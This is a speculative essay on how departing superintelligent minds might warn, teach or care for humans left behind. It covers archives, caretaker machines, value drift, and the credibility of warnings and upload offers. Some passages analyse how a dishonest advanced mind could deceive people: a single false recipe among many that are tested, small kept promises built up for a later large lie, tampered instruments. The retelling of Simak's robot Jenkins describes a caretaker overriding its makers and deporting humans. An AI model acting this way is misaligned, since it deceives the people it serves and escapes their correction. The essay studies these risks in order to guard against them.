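The test is generous because it includes only things the insect's model already covers. A butterfly's instincts can't warn it about a field that a farmer sprayed yesterday. In *Re: The Singularity*, Kessell-Haak (1998) replied to Finney that chimpanzees are a better comparison. Caged chimpanzees can partly predict what humans will do in and around the cage, but they can't understand the concepts behind it at all. They may know when dinner is coming but not that the zoo is about to close. A message would be most useful to the left behind if it was about something like the zoo closing.

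Vinge's example of a dog's mind, which gains no human insight from a thousand years of very fast thinking, can be reconciled with Finney's argument. A dog knows that a walk will follow when its owner picks up the lead, and Finney meant this sort of understanding. Vinge argues that extra time doesn't deepen it. If people are to advanced minds as dogs are to people, even 6,500 years with the terabyte would be wasted.

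The comparison with dogs may underrate people, though. A dog can't write anything down, so every dog starts from nearly nothing. Human brains have hardly changed in the last thousand years, yet doctors have gone from bleeding their patients to editing genes. People can also follow written rules one at a time, so with enough paper and patience they could in principle work through any computation an advanced mind set out for them.

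But someone can follow every step without understanding what the steps are for, and following them all can take too long to be practical. An ordinary computer chip carries out more than a billion steps a second. Someone checking one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 years to get through one second of the chip's work, and might still not understand it.

Some ideas might therefore take longer to explain in human terms than anyone could spend studying them. Suppose that each new idea depends on ten simpler ones, that each of those depends on ten simpler still, and that a reader can learn one thing a minute. An idea six layers above what the reader already knows would take about a year of full-time study, and an idea nine layers above it would take more than nine hundred years. Real subjects take less time than this, because the same piece of algebra turns up in thousands of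 places and students only have to learn it once. No one knows how much time such overlap would save with an advanced mind's ideas. Vinge wrote in 1998 that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances, which is a weaker claim than that nobody could understand it.

Some things might also be impossible to convey, however long the explanation. Someone born blind can learn all of optics without finding out what red looks like, and advanced minds might have senses or feelings that people lack. This would matter much less for their warnings than for their poetry, since a blind person can still act on a warning that the stove is red hot.

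### Instructions and lessons

Advanced minds could leave instructions without explanations. A patient can take two pills with food and get better without learning any chemistry. Hanson, who also replied to Finney in 1998, anticipated Grace's point that nobody can give an ant a job. He argued that software is usually much simpler than an ant but has a brighter future, because programmers can easily give it instructions. Misunderstandings are rare, he added, because nobody bothers to give software instructions beyond its abilities. He thought humans were flexible enough that advanced minds could explain to them any job humans were able to do.

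People who are given instructions without reasons can't tell when the instructions no longer apply. "Plant in March", for example, is good advice until the climate changes. They also can't check the instructions in the usual way, by asking whether the reasons make sense. They can still test some instructions by trying them, as doctors could by giving an unfamiliar medicine to a few volunteers, but nobody can safely test a warning such as "never dig here".

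Chiang's scientists can check only some of what they get from metahumans. Experiments have confirmed one human decipherment of ten-year-old metahuman papers on the genetics of tissue matching. But to study the collider under the Gobi, the scientists use a neutrino detector that metahumans designed and humans can't explain. If the detector were faulty or misleading, they might attribute its false readings to the collider.

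Testing part of a message protects against careless senders much better than against dishonest ones. Suppose the message contains a thousand recipes and 50 of them are wrong. If people test 60 at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. But if only one recipe is wrong, they have a 94 per cent chance of missing it, and one might be all a dishonest sender needs. Humans send false messages to insects. Farmers bait traps with the scent that female moths use to attract mates, and the males understand the signal and fly in.

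Teaching people in small steps would let them check much more. Two days after his reply to Finney, Hanson pointed out that children work full time at understanding the adult world and nearly all succeed. He inferred that people could understand advanced minds better by spending more time on it, with no obvious limit. A good course would start from what its readers already knew and give them a prediction to test at each step, so they never had to take more than one step on trust.

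Hanson's comparison with a child works only if people are more like the child than like a puppy, which Vinge's dog example puts in doubt. A child's brain is growing into an adult's, while a puppy in the same house hears just as much talk and never learns to join in. Teaching is also slow. A student who can hear only three gigabytes in a lifetime might die before reaching the advanced lessons, and a warning about next year's earthquake would come too late if its readers needed years of teaching to understand it.

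### Interpreters

A mind of middling ability could spare people most of this study by interpreting between them and the advanced minds. There might be many such minds. In the 1998 debate, Michael Lorrey predicted that a whole range of civilisations would live side by side, some of them incomprehensible to one another. If each could understand those closest to it in ability, a message could pass down from one to the next. The interpreter might also be part of an advanced mind. Vinge expected such minds to communicate at many different bandwidths and to contain components of roughly human ability, so an advanced mind could perhaps assign one of these components to talk to people.

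A message loses something with each interpreter it passes through. If ten interpreters each preserve 90 per cent of what matters, about 35 per cent reaches the reader. If they each preserve 99 per cent, the reader gets about 90 per cent.

The reader would also have to trust the translation, since only the interpreter could compare it with the original. Comparing translations from two interpreters working separately could expose mistakes, and perhaps lies. But this safeguard would be weak if one advanced mind had made both interpreters, because they might have the same faults.

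Chiang's story suggests why interpreters might be scarce. The human parents of a metahuman child can either allow the child to use neural transfer and watch it become incomprehensible to them, or restrict access during the child's formative years. For a metahuman, the editor writes, restriction is a deprivation like that of Kaspar Hauser, a nineteenth-century German youth who said he had grown up alone in a dark cell. A child who knew both cultures might make an excellent interpreter, but few parents would raise one under that restriction. The share of human parents who choose the gene therapy that makes a child metahuman has fallen almost to zero, so hardly any new families connect the two groups.

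An interpreter that was free to improve itself might also grow until people could no longer understand it. One that agreed not to improve itself would give up a great deal for its readers, and it would have to keep working for as long as they had questions.

### Changing the reader

The remaining option is to make the readers more intelligent. In 1993 Vinge thought direct links into the brain seemed feasible at low rates, and that even 100 bits a second would be very useful to some stroke victims. At that rate, delivering a terabyte would take about 2,500 years. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second and deliver it in about three months. But he suggested that a fast link that added to the brain's own pathways might have to be installed while the embryo's brain was forming. Chiang's gene therapy has much the same restriction, so it too would be useless to adults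 already left behind.

A faster connection might not produce faster understanding. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people use about 10 bits of information a second in tasks as different as typing and remembering. They count only information that changes the result, so how hard a typist hits a key doesn't count. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Working out what a difficult message means is deliberate thought, so the limit would apply even if they are right. An enhancement would therefore have to change how people think as well as how much information reaches them.

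The gradual therapy that Chiang's editor hopes for could eventually let people read the metahuman papers in the original and check them as metahumans do. But they would no longer be independent judges, because they would be checking the senders' claims with abilities that the senders might have designed. If the therapy also made people more inclined to agree with metahumans, they could not discover this by rereading the papers.

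The people left behind might not get to choose whether to be upgraded. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Are posthumans understandable?*, asked whether superintelligences that valued humans would upgrade them by force. He wrote that he could see excellent arguments on both sides, and that the arguments changed every month.

If people did have a choice, a few volunteers could go first and change a little at a time, while friends who had not changed questioned them at every stage. The friends could watch for new opinions that the volunteers couldn't justify. The volunteers could also interpret for everyone else until they too became hard to follow.

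## Whether a message or a caretaker would last

Even a clear message would be useless if it crumbled before people needed it. The wait might be a few centuries for the descendants of people who refused enhancement, or fifty million years for Vinge's survivors. Plans exist for messages meant to last that long, but the senders are present-day humans writing for whoever comes after them.

### A letter to another species

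Christiano (2018), in *Sending a message to the future*, imagined that humans had driven themselves extinct but left other complex animals alive. Another intelligent species might then evolve, and a message from humans could help it avoid the same fate. He guessed that spending about $10 million on such a message could make extinction from causes other than AI about 1/300 less bad. The estimate excludes AI because an AI that had replaced humanity would probably still be around, leaving no room for a new species.

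*Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), includes some of the guesses behind such a figure. Christiano thought that if every animal larger than a lizard died, the lizards' descendants would more likely than not reach space one day. Wiblin recalled that a careful message was supposed to raise their chance of survival by one percentage point. If these descendants have a 50 per cent chance of appearing, multiplying the two gives 1/200, so a figure of 1/300 would require them to find and understand the message about two-thirds of the time. The result also depends on how much their civilisation would be worth. Christiano said he would be pretty happy for the lizards to take over if humans were gone, but anyone who valued their future half as much as a human one would have to halve the benefit.

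Christiano's later figures were less optimistic. In the interview, he raised the likely cost to $100 million. In a follow-up post, *Could we send a message to the distant future?*, he required only a better than 25 per cent chance that the new species would find the message. At 25 per cent, with his other guesses unchanged, the benefit falls to 1/800. At the higher cost, each dollar would achieve about a twenty-seventh of what he first thought. He still considered the idea worth a few months of somebody's time, though probably less valuable than work on the risks from AI.

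Christiano suggested deciding what to write by asking what one would tell people in the year 1700. They could use lessons from later history, research on how countries keep the peace, and a good windmill design. He would warn them about problems they had not noticed yet and leave out how to build nuclear weapons. Wiblin proposed sending the game theory of mutually assured destruction instead, though that would reveal that such weapons are possible, an information hazard of the kind Bostrom described.

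The people of 1700 are much more like those left behind than like intelligent lizards. They were human and could read, and a patient writer could have explained almost anything to them in their own language.

### Leading people to the message

Christiano's follow-up aimed to leave 100 megabytes that would last 500 million years and that a civilisation like humanity's in 1900 could find. He was fairly confident that buried data could survive. He had also expected a landmark to be easy, until he learned how thoroughly the Earth's surface changes. Erosion wears rocks down, sediment buries them, and moving plates rearrange the continents.

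He proposed burying about a hundred full copies of the message and between 10,000 and 100,000 small maps showing where the copies were. If the new species has a one in 35,000 chance of finding any particular map, it has about a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one when there are 10,000 maps, and about a 94 per cent chance when there are 100,000. These figures assume that each map survives or is destroyed independently of the others, but a single ice sheet could scrape away thousands. The maps would also have to describe places on a planet whose coastlines had since changed.

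The researcher Jan Kulveit suggested using the Kursk Magnetic Anomaly in Russia, an iron deposit so large that people had noticed its magnetic effect by 1773. It lies on a craton, a very old and stable piece of continental crust, and any industrial civilisation would want the iron. Smaller magnetic objects there could mark the exact spot. A comment on *Could we send a message to the distant future?* calculates that a ball of magnetite with a radius of one metre would disturb the Earth's field by over 10 per cent at a distance of 100 metres. But the calculation overstates how easily magnetite is magnetised by a factor of about a million. With the usual value, the disturbance drops below 10 per cent about two metres from the ball's centre, and instruments from the 1930s could detect it only within about 17 metres. For those instruments to detect a ball from 100 metres away, it would have to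 be roughly twelve metres across and weigh some 4,000 tonnes. A mining company could build that, but the ball would also have to be distinguishable from the natural ore around it.

Advanced minds writing to people they had left behind could avoid most of this trouble, because they would often know where those people were. If a sleeper lies under a mountain, they could put the message in the same rock, so that it moves with the sleeper as the continents drift. They could leave a message for people still living in a valley in the village square.

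### What the readers would already know

In *Showing Off to the Universe*, Wolfram (2018) considered what beacons lasting billions of years should contain, and called the problem "in some ways unsolvable" because it depends on what knowledge and meaning are. Christiano was more hopeful, pointing out that archaeologists have deciphered scraps that nobody wrote for them, whereas this message would be enormous and its writers would be trying hard to make it clear. He imagined a dictionary of 10,000 concepts, each with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempted definitions.

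That dictionary would not fit his target of 100 megabytes. It needs a million pictures, which leaves 100 bytes for each, enough for a black-and-white sketch 28 dots wide and 28 high. At a more comfortable 100 kilobytes per picture, the dictionary would fill 100 gigabytes.

Those left behind would not need the dictionary, at least at first. *The Apkallu Initiative* (Long, 2018) is a closer comparison. It proposes an artefact to help a small group of human survivors rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. The artefact's readers would have hands, families and weather, so they would understand a picture of a person planting seeds.

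Language would still become a problem for people who stayed awake. Few English speakers can read *Beowulf* without training, though it is only about a thousand years old. According to Science News' *Dear Future Earthlings*, people speak between 6,000 and 7,000 languages, and by some estimates one disappears every two weeks. At that rate they would all be gone in about 250 years, although the rate would surely slow as only the widely spoken ones remained. The article recommends writing in several languages, as the makers of the Rosetta Stone did.

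A message for a sleeper who spends fifty million years in a bobble would have to last much longer than one for her neighbour's great-grandchildren. But it could be in plain English, because she would come out speaking the same language she went in with, and the departing minds would know which one it was.

### A warning that invites digging

The best-known attempt to write to the distant future is a plan to mark a nuclear-waste store in salt beds about 650 metres below the New Mexico desert. The markers had to discourage people from drilling there for 10,000 years. In a 1993 study for Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, Trauth, Hora and Guzowski presented designs from two teams of experts, including fields of giant stone spikes and menacing earthworks. The teams recommended many copies of the warning and several levels of detail, from a simple sign of danger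 to technical information about the waste. The written warnings would be in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo.

One of the simplest ideas was to leave blank space where later readers could add a translation into their own language. The message could then stay readable for 10,000 years if somebody renewed the translation every three centuries, or about 33 times. Monks could do this kind of work for Latin books because they lived beside them continuously, but sleepers on an empty planet would have nobody to do it.

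Wiblin read out part of the Sandia text on his podcast, including the line "This place is not a place of honor". He thought anyone who found it would be insanely curious, take the place for a religious site, and dig. In the 1993 study, those lines describe the feeling that the whole site should convey without words. His objection is still good, since a field of giant spikes would make most archaeologists want to dig, and the grandeur of the pyramids did not deter grave robbers.

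*Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) suggests storing archives inside nuclear-waste repositories such as Onkalo in Finland, whose tunnels lie 420 metres down in granite. The tunnels already exist, and they might attract archaeologists, whose curiosity would help an archive but defeat a warning to stay away. Most of the radioactivity would have gone by the time another species evolved, perhaps 100 million years from now. But human readers might arrive after 5,000 years, and an archive would then give them a reason to dig into waste that could kill them. A repository would therefore be a terrible place to leave a message for people if nobody could predict when they would return.

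### Data on the Moon

Turchin and Denkenberger prefer the Moon, which has no weather or moving tectonic plates, for anything that must last 100 million years. They also review ways to record data. Most of the lifetimes below are the makers' claims, and nobody has been able to confirm them by waiting that long.

| Medium | Claimed lifetime | Capacity | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-coated Blu-ray disc | 1,000 years | 100 gigabytes | A Blu-ray drive and a computer |
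| Rosetta disk, with text etched in nickel | 10,000 years | Tens of thousands of pages | A microscope |
| Ceramic plate in an Austrian salt mine | 1 million years | 5 million characters | A magnifier |
| Tungsten disc coated in silicon nitride | At least 1 million years | About 100 gigabytes | A very powerful microscope |
| Quartz marked by a laser | 13 billion years at 190 °C | 360 terabytes on a coin-sized piece | A sophisticated optical reader |

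Only the last two would have much chance of reaching Vinge's survivors, and the engineers had recorded only a short text in quartz when the paper appeared. A medium that lasts can also fail because nobody can read it. A Blu-ray disc might well outlast the last Blu-ray drive. The Rosetta disk handles this problem better than most because its text starts large and shrinks as it spirals inwards, which shows a finder that there is more to read and that a microscope would help.

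Tiny meteorites wear away at least 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of the Moon's surface every million years, so they would remove only one or two centimetres during the fifty million years that Vinge's survivors slept. Larger rocks are more dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a one-kilogram meteorite hits any given ten-metre square of ground about once every 25 million years. A store in the open would therefore have only about a 14 per cent chance of escaping every such hit over fifty million years. They expect digital data buried a few metres down to stay safe for hundreds of millions of years.

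People would need a marker to find a buried disc. Turchin and Denkenberger propose crashing objects into the Moon to make a pattern of craters that points to the archive. Craters ten metres across would be cheap to make, but people would probably find them only after returning to space. To be visible through a one-metre telescope on Earth, the craters would have to be about 500 metres across, and each would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing many thousands of tonnes. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore propose writing a short, urgent warning on the side that faces Earth and keeping the main archive in a cold crater near a pole, where biological samples would decay more slowly. Vinge's survivors have spacecraft and could fetch the archive, but farmers whose grandparents had refused enhancement might see the marker and have no way to reach the archive.

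Their archive would also record humanity's last days. A machine on the Moon would receive about 100 kilobytes of news a day from Earth, or 37 megabytes a year. If the news stopped, the machine would drop the finished disc into a hole and cover it. Vinge's survivors could have learned from such a disc whether everyone had died or departed. Sending a small archive on somebody else's lander might cost about $1 million, while a purpose-built lander could easily cost $1 billion. Either cost would be trivial for a civilisation able to leave the solar system.

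In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, the American entrepreneur and brain researcher Jeff Hawkins proposes putting the archive in satellites orbiting the Sun. People on Earth could keep adding to it but could not erase anything, and a later species would have to retrieve a satellite to read it. Orbits have to be chosen carefully. The LAGEOS satellite, launched in 1976, carries a plaque that the astronomer Carl Sagan designed for distant descendants, but it should fall to Earth after about 8.4 million years, more than forty million years before the time of Vinge's survivors.

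### Writing in atoms

A message could also be part of the ground. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, became a natural nuclear reactor. French scientists worked this out in 1972 after noticing that uranium from the site contained slightly too little of one isotope, a form of an element with a particular atomic weight. Nobody had left the evidence on purpose, but it had lasted forty times as long as Vinge's survivors slept.

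In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), uploaded travellers visit a planet called Swift and find that its atoms are unusually heavy isotopes. A long-departed civilisation, the Transmuters, changed the atoms to attract attention. They also stored information inside the neutrons and left further markers leading from one universe to the next. Two of the travellers follow the trail through an enormous number of universes without meeting a living Transmuter.

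The isotopes make an excellent beacon because a visitor can detect them from space and weather can't turn them back into ordinary ones. The story relies on invented physics for the writing on neutrons. As far as physicists know, all neutrons are identical, so nobody could write on one.

Even in the novel, astronomers with good instruments could notice the isotope beacon, but reading the message in the neutrons takes far more advanced physics. That difficulty might be sensible if the Transmuters wanted to keep dangerous knowledge from beginners. The message would be useless to people near present human ability, who would know that somebody had written to them but couldn't read it. Senders who wanted to reach those people could use the isotopes to attract attention and leave a simpler message there.

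### Machines that must keep working

Unlike a disc, a caretaker could translate an old word, notice that a river had moved or treat a sick child. It could also go looking for the people it was meant to help. But it would need energy, repairs and a reliable understanding of its purpose.

Present machines would not last nearly long enough. Hawkins thinks that antennas and electronics would fail within a hundred years without maintenance, and Turchin and Denkenberger give a radio transmitter on the Moon several hundred years at most. One comment on *Could we send a message to the distant future?* proposes a satellite with a purely mechanical computer that would drop a capsule to Earth every 25 to 50 years. Even at one every 50 years, it would need ten million capsules to cover Christiano's 500 million years. According to another comment, machinery probably could not work for so long unless it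 could build things molecule by molecule, in which case it might survive as an "eternal nest of ants".

If machines could rebuild one another, ordinary breakdowns would hardly matter. Suppose ten caretakers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the working ones replace the broken ones before the next year begins. The group dies out only if all ten fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, in any given year, and about half a per cent over fifty million years. Sunlight could power them, as it has powered plants for much longer. An asteroid or a shared design fault could still destroy all ten at once, so it would help to spread them out and vary their designs.

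The machines' goals would be harder to preserve than their bodies. Ten machines failing at that rate need about one replacement a year, or fifty million in all. If each replacement carried a one in a million chance of an unnoticed change in its goals, about fifty would have changed goals. To keep the chance of even one such change below 1 per cent, the risk per replacement would have to be no more than about one in five billion. Similarly, lineages of living things have lasted for billions of years because organisms repair themselves and reproduce, but almost none of those lineages still does what it did at the start.

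Value drift of this kind is easier to prevent in a caretaker than in a mind that keeps redesigning itself, because a caretaker's instructions can stay exactly the same. A group of caretakers could compare a replacement's instructions with their own, character by character, before switching it on. They would then reject a bad copy unless most of them already had the same fault.

But fixed instructions become outdated. Suppose the departing minds tell their caretakers to protect the people of a valley, and a thousand years later the river has flooded the valley and the people have moved to the hills. A caretaker that follows its instructions literally would keep guarding the flooded valley. It could instead follow the people because its makers would have wanted that, but then it would be interpreting its instructions, and its interpretation can gradually change even if the text stays the same.

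### The robot in *City*

The American writer Clifford Simak followed such a caretaker for thousands of years in *City* (1952), a novel of linked stories. Most humans move to Jupiter, where they take on new bodies with much richer senses and lose any wish to come home. On Earth, a robot called Jenkins, who once served the Webster family, looks after the Dogs, whom one of the Websters taught to speak. The Dogs give him a new body for his seven-thousandth birthday. Simak thus solves the repair problem by having the caretaker's charges maintain it, which works only if they are grateful and capable.

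Jenkins has to make decisions that no Webster prepared him for. The Dogs have built a society that does not kill. When a young human invents the bow and arrow and shoots a bird, Jenkins fears that humans will bring killing back, so he takes the few humans who are still awake to another world and leaves this one to the Dogs. Later, ants start building a structure that could cover the Earth. Jenkins wakes a sleeping Webster to ask what to do, and Webster tells him to poison them. Jenkins decides against it, and the Dogs eventually leave Earth to the ants.

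Jenkins never stops caring for others, but the humans who built him might not have approved of whom he chose to care for. He stays gentle and patient, and he uses those qualities to remove the last waking humans from their planet. This failure is worse for them than a breakdown, which would have left them where they were. The Dogs would say he understood his job better than his makers did. Fixed instructions to put humans first would have prevented his choice, but they might also have made him help humans rule the Dogs.

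Simak's story assumes that one robot can go on learning for thousands of years without going mad or falling under someone else's control. It also assumes that nobody checks his decisions. A group of caretakers, or humans on Jupiter who occasionally called, might have stopped him from deporting anyone.

*City* also describes the loss of a record. Its stories are presented as legends that the Dogs tell around their fires, and most of the Dog scholars who comment on them doubt that humans ever existed. Jenkins's help lasted long enough to raise a civilisation, but its scholars can't tell who sent the help. A disc on the Moon would have settled the question, unless the Dogs took that for a legend too.

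### A copy that the caretaker cannot change

An archive can last for a very long time because it does nothing, but its advice will stay the same even after becoming wrong. A caretaker can correct the advice, explain it and apologise for it, but it can also use each of those abilities to mislead people.

Advanced minds could leave both an archive and a caretaker. If the archive has a 60 per cent chance of lasting until people need it, the caretaker has a 20 per cent chance, and they fail independently, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one lasts. The caretaker could also copy the archive onto fresh material every thousand years, so the archive could use cheap discs that anybody could read, and keep its language up to date.

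But the same caretaker could alter the text, by mistake or on purpose. The senders should therefore put another copy where the caretaker could not reach it, preferably in a form that nobody could erase, as Hawkins proposed for his satellites. People could then compare the caretaker's version with the original. They would have to be able to reach the second copy without the caretaker's help, so a cave would be much better than the Moon for people without rockets.

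If the caretaker and the archive disagreed, the caretaker might have gone wrong, or the archive might be out of date. If people could not safely test which was right, they would have to decide whether to trust the caretaker, which had been kind to them all their lives, or an archive left long ago by minds that had since departed.

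## Whether help would be accepted, and what it would do to those who accept it

A timely, plainly worded warning can still save few people if most don't believe it. This happens in Egan's *Diaspora*, long before the travellers reach the planet with the altered atoms. By the late thirtieth century, most people in the solar system are software living in computer networks called polises. They call the biological humans who remain on Earth fleshers. Danny Reviews distinguishes "statics", who have tried to stay close to the ancestral human form, from "exuberants", who have altered themselves, sometimes drastically.

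Then an observatory on the Moon detects gravitational waves from two nearby neutron stars that are about to collide and hit Earth with gamma rays. According to Egan's synopsis, nobody had expected the collision for another seven million years. Two polis citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, borrow abandoned robot bodies and go to warn the fleshers of Atlanta. They can offer an escape called the Introdus, which Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)* describes as a device that uploads people with a scan that destroys the body. Many fleshers suspect a trick. The visitors save some lives, but the burst devastates Earth.

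The fleshers have good reasons to doubt the warning. It contradicts the physics everyone had relied on, and it comes from two visitors who first came to Atlanta twenty-one years earlier and whom the fleshers do not know well. The visitors' remedy is for the fleshers to let a machine take them apart and then to live with the visitors' own kind.

### When a lie would look the same

Suppose people had put the chance of such a disaster this year at one in a million. Honest minds would certainly warn them if it were coming. Let f be the chance that the minds would send the same warning if nothing were coming. If f is one in a thousand, the warning has only about a one in a thousand chance of being true. It is more likely true than false only if f is below one in a million. If the minds can forge evidence perfectly, their charts and recordings would not improve these odds, because a liar would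 supply them too.

People believe unlikely reports every day. A liar has thousands of stories to choose from, so the chance that they would tell any particular one is usually tiny. The fleshers have more reason for doubt, because minds that wanted everyone to upload would have an obvious reason to choose a disaster that people could escape only by uploading. The same minds would be easier to believe if they warned of a flood and told people to walk uphill.

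People can sensibly act on a warning they think is probably false. If a town of 10,000 gives the warning a one in a thousand chance of being true, and the burst would kill 90 per cent of those who made no preparations, the town should expect nine deaths on average if it ignores the warning. Preventing those deaths may justify stocking the cellars for a week.

Uploading is a much bigger step because nobody can undo it. Let q be the chance that the warning is true, d the chance that someone who stays will die if it is, and k the chance that the upload is a deadly trap if the warning is false. If the offer is honest whenever the warning is true, uploading gives a better chance of survival when

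qd > (1 − q)k.

If d is 90 per cent and k is 50 per cent, q has to exceed about 36 per cent. Someone who thinks uploading kills the original person and leaves only a copy should refuse even if the warning is certainly true, unless leaving a copy matters to them.

Minds in Yatima's position would therefore do best to ask first for whatever small precautions would help, and to keep the larger offer open until the burst had proved them right. Yatima uploads one flesher, Orlando, after he is mortally wounded in the storms that follow the burst. But rescuers who wait this long can't reach everyone in time, and a dying man is in no state to think carefully about whether he wants to become software.

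### What could make an offer believable

People can check some warnings without trusting the sender. If advanced minds gave the position of an approaching asteroid, anyone with a good telescope could look for it and work out its orbit. Checking a warning about the neutron stars would take a gravitational-wave detector, so people who expect to be left behind have a reason to build their own instruments and keep the skill to use them.

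A mind that could deceive people perfectly might also tamper with the detector, or with the eyes of the person reading it. But a mind with that much power could upload people without their agreement, so the fact that it asks is some evidence of good faith, though it might also ask because a law requires consent or because other minds are watching.

A record of kept promises can be weak evidence that a mind is honest. If an honest mind keeps every promise and a dishonest one keeps half, ten kept promises raise the odds of honesty about a thousandfold. But a patient deceiver would keep nearly all its small promises so that people would believe a large lie later. If it keeps 99 per cent of them, ten kept promises raise the odds by only about a tenth, and raising them a thousandfold would take around 690. The most useful promises are those that took substantial resources to keep, or that the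 mind could have gained by breaking. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence still, because they mainly show that the sender knows a great deal, which recipients would already assume.

An offer is also more believable if people are free to refuse it or take their time, because swindlers rush their victims. But an honest mind would have to rush people too if gamma rays were on the way, which would make its offer harder to believe.

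The most natural witnesses would be people who had already accepted help. If a flesher's brother uploads and then calls home to say that he is well, she has better evidence than a stranger's word. But if she fears that uploading changes what people want, his contentment won't reassure her, because she would expect him to seem content even if her fear were correct.

### Ten people in Buchanan

In *The Harvest*, a novel from the early 1990s by the Canadian writer Robert Charles Wilson, some people turn down an honest offer of immortality from aliens. The aliens' ship orbits Earth in silence for a year. Then everyone falls asleep, and the aliens, called the Travellers, ask each person in a dream whether they want to live forever. Accepting means "abandoning the thingness of being folk", as SF Encyclopedia's *Wilson, Robert Charles* puts it. About one person in ten thousand refuses, apparently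 many more than the aliens expected, according to Challenging Destiny's *The Harvest*. One of them is Matt Wheeler, a doctor in the small town of Buchanan, Oregon, whose daughter accepts.

The people who accept look the same and go on walking around the town for a while, but the refusers feel that these people are no longer human. One by one, those who accepted leave their bodies behind as empty skins. Barbour recounts in *More Than Human* that the changed humans gradually take over running Earth from the Travellers and debate what to do about the few who refused. Most of the refusers are "subtly herded" into areas where machines called Helpers provide everything people need, but a few, including one stubborn old man, insist on living outside.

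Readers on the Goodreads page for *The Harvest* quote the novel at length. One character thinks the name "Helper" suggests "a blunt, totalitarian benevolence". Another worries that if people pray to the thing for help, "it will help, and it won't stop helping". Neither character accuses the machines of lying or meaning harm.

The changed humans may still owe something to Wheeler and the others who declined the generous offer of immortality, although one could argue that nobody has to keep giving presents to people who return them. In choosing to stay human, Wheeler did not agree to give up hospitals, colleagues or a working power station, and he loses most of these because nearly everyone else has gone. If one in ten thousand people stayed out of eight billion, there would be 800,000 left, or about one for every 190 square kilometres of land.

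Villagers who move to the city don't usually owe compensation to the neighbours they leave, even if the village shop closes as a result, and this counts against a general duty to keep everything going. But the emigrants in *The Harvest* also dig deep into the planet to build and fuel a starship, and reviewers on Goodreads mention increasingly violent storms caused by the aliens' activities. People who wreck a neighbour's roof must repair it, even if the neighbour turned down their earlier gift. The departing minds would likewise owe repairs for the damage they caused, even if they felt no generosity at all. The refusers also had a claim to take part in the debate about their own future.

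In the dream, the Travellers made matters worse by asking everyone at once, so each person had to answer without knowing what the others would choose. Someone might be happy to stay human if a tenth of her town stayed, but not if she would be almost alone. If the Travellers had asked everyone for a provisional answer, announced the result and then asked again, some refusers would probably have gone and others might have stayed together.

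### Keeping the door open

The simplest remedy for a bad guess is to let people change their minds. Someone who refuses at thirty may want to accept at eighty, and one Goodreads reviewer, writing in Russian, observes that even a person who had turned down eternal life would want to go on existing when death was near. Keeping the offer open also makes the first decision less frightening, because people who refuse can accept later. Accepting can't be undone, so anyone in doubt should wait, provided that waiting is safe.

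People who accept such an offer leave their community and do not return. If births balance deaths in a community and 2 per cent of its members accept each year, its population will halve in 34 years and fall to about 13 per cent of its original size after a century. Each departure also makes staying harder for the rest, who may lose a teacher or their only dentist. A community could disappear this way even if most of its members wanted it to survive.

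Withdrawing the offer would protect the community by trapping people in it. A woman with a fatal illness shouldn't have to die because her village needs a teacher. It would be better to keep the offer open and make staying easier, for example by providing a machine that does dental work. The advanced minds could also stop mentioning the offer, as long as everybody knew how to ask about it. If they left the solar system, they would have to leave behind a way to accept the offer and something that could explain it.

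Children are a harder case because a baby can't answer for itself the way Wheeler's daughter could. If the offer stays open, parents who refuse on a child's behalf only postpone the decision, but accepting is permanent, which is a strong reason to wait until the child has grown up.

Waiting has its own risks. In most societies before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, while in rich countries today fewer than one in a hundred do. Parents who refuse both the transformation and all medical help would therefore take a far greater risk with their child's life than parents who refuse only the transformation. Waiting also rules out treatments that have to be given early, like the embryo therapy in Chiang's story.

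Courts in many countries let an adult refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds but will order one for a dying child over the parents' objections. Advanced minds could follow the same rule and step in to save a child's life without making the child one of themselves. Parents would have reason to worry about who decided when a life was in danger, because minds that thought ordinary ageing was a fatal disease would consider every child to be in danger.

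### Living on what others provide

The most common objection to help is that it makes people dependent. This objection is partly practical and partly about dignity, and the two parts need different answers.

The practical worry is that people who receive all their food from machines may stop farming. After three generations, nobody alive would ever have grown a crop, and whoever controls the machines could get almost anything by threatening to turn them off. The machines might also break down, or their goals might change.

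The left behind might depend on a single supplier that needed nothing from them. Most people today also depend on strangers for food, but they are fairly safe because they have many suppliers, who need customers and can replace one another. The left behind could reduce the danger by keeping some farms and workshops going, even though machines would do the work better. In *The Harvest*, the refusers distrust a filter that the aliens install on the water supply, and one Goodreads reviewer points out that they could dig a well. It would be sensible for a community to dig the well and keep the filter, though doing both would take more work.

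The worry about dignity is that people with nothing important to do will find their lives empty, even if their supplies are reliable. Yudkowsky made this case in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay on Banks's fictional Culture. The Culture has solved scarcity so completely that its citizens regard money as "a crude, over-complicated and inefficient form of rationing". They live for about four hundred healthy years, and a Mind provides whatever they want.

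Yudkowsky compared the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan raises the army and beats her himself. Yudkowsky thought the story would make more sense if Aslan were absent and the children had to defeat her. The Culture's humans are in the children's position, because the Minds don't need them and yet, he wrote, "the humans need to be needed". Banks wrote that good works in other societies were the Culture's only justification for its pleasant life. Yudkowsky answered that the Minds could do that work better and faster on their own, and that a life worth living shouldn't need such an excuse.

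Yudkowsky wanted people to grow beyond present human intelligence themselves, at a pace that was good for them, and later decide what other minds to create. Until then, he thought, greater minds should stay off people's "playing field" unless people's emotions were changed. Those who chose to be left behind have probably turned down new emotions too, so they would need greater minds to keep away. On this view, advanced minds may do people more good by leaving than by staying to look after them. He made an exception for rescue, which he thought should happen as fast as possible and then stop.

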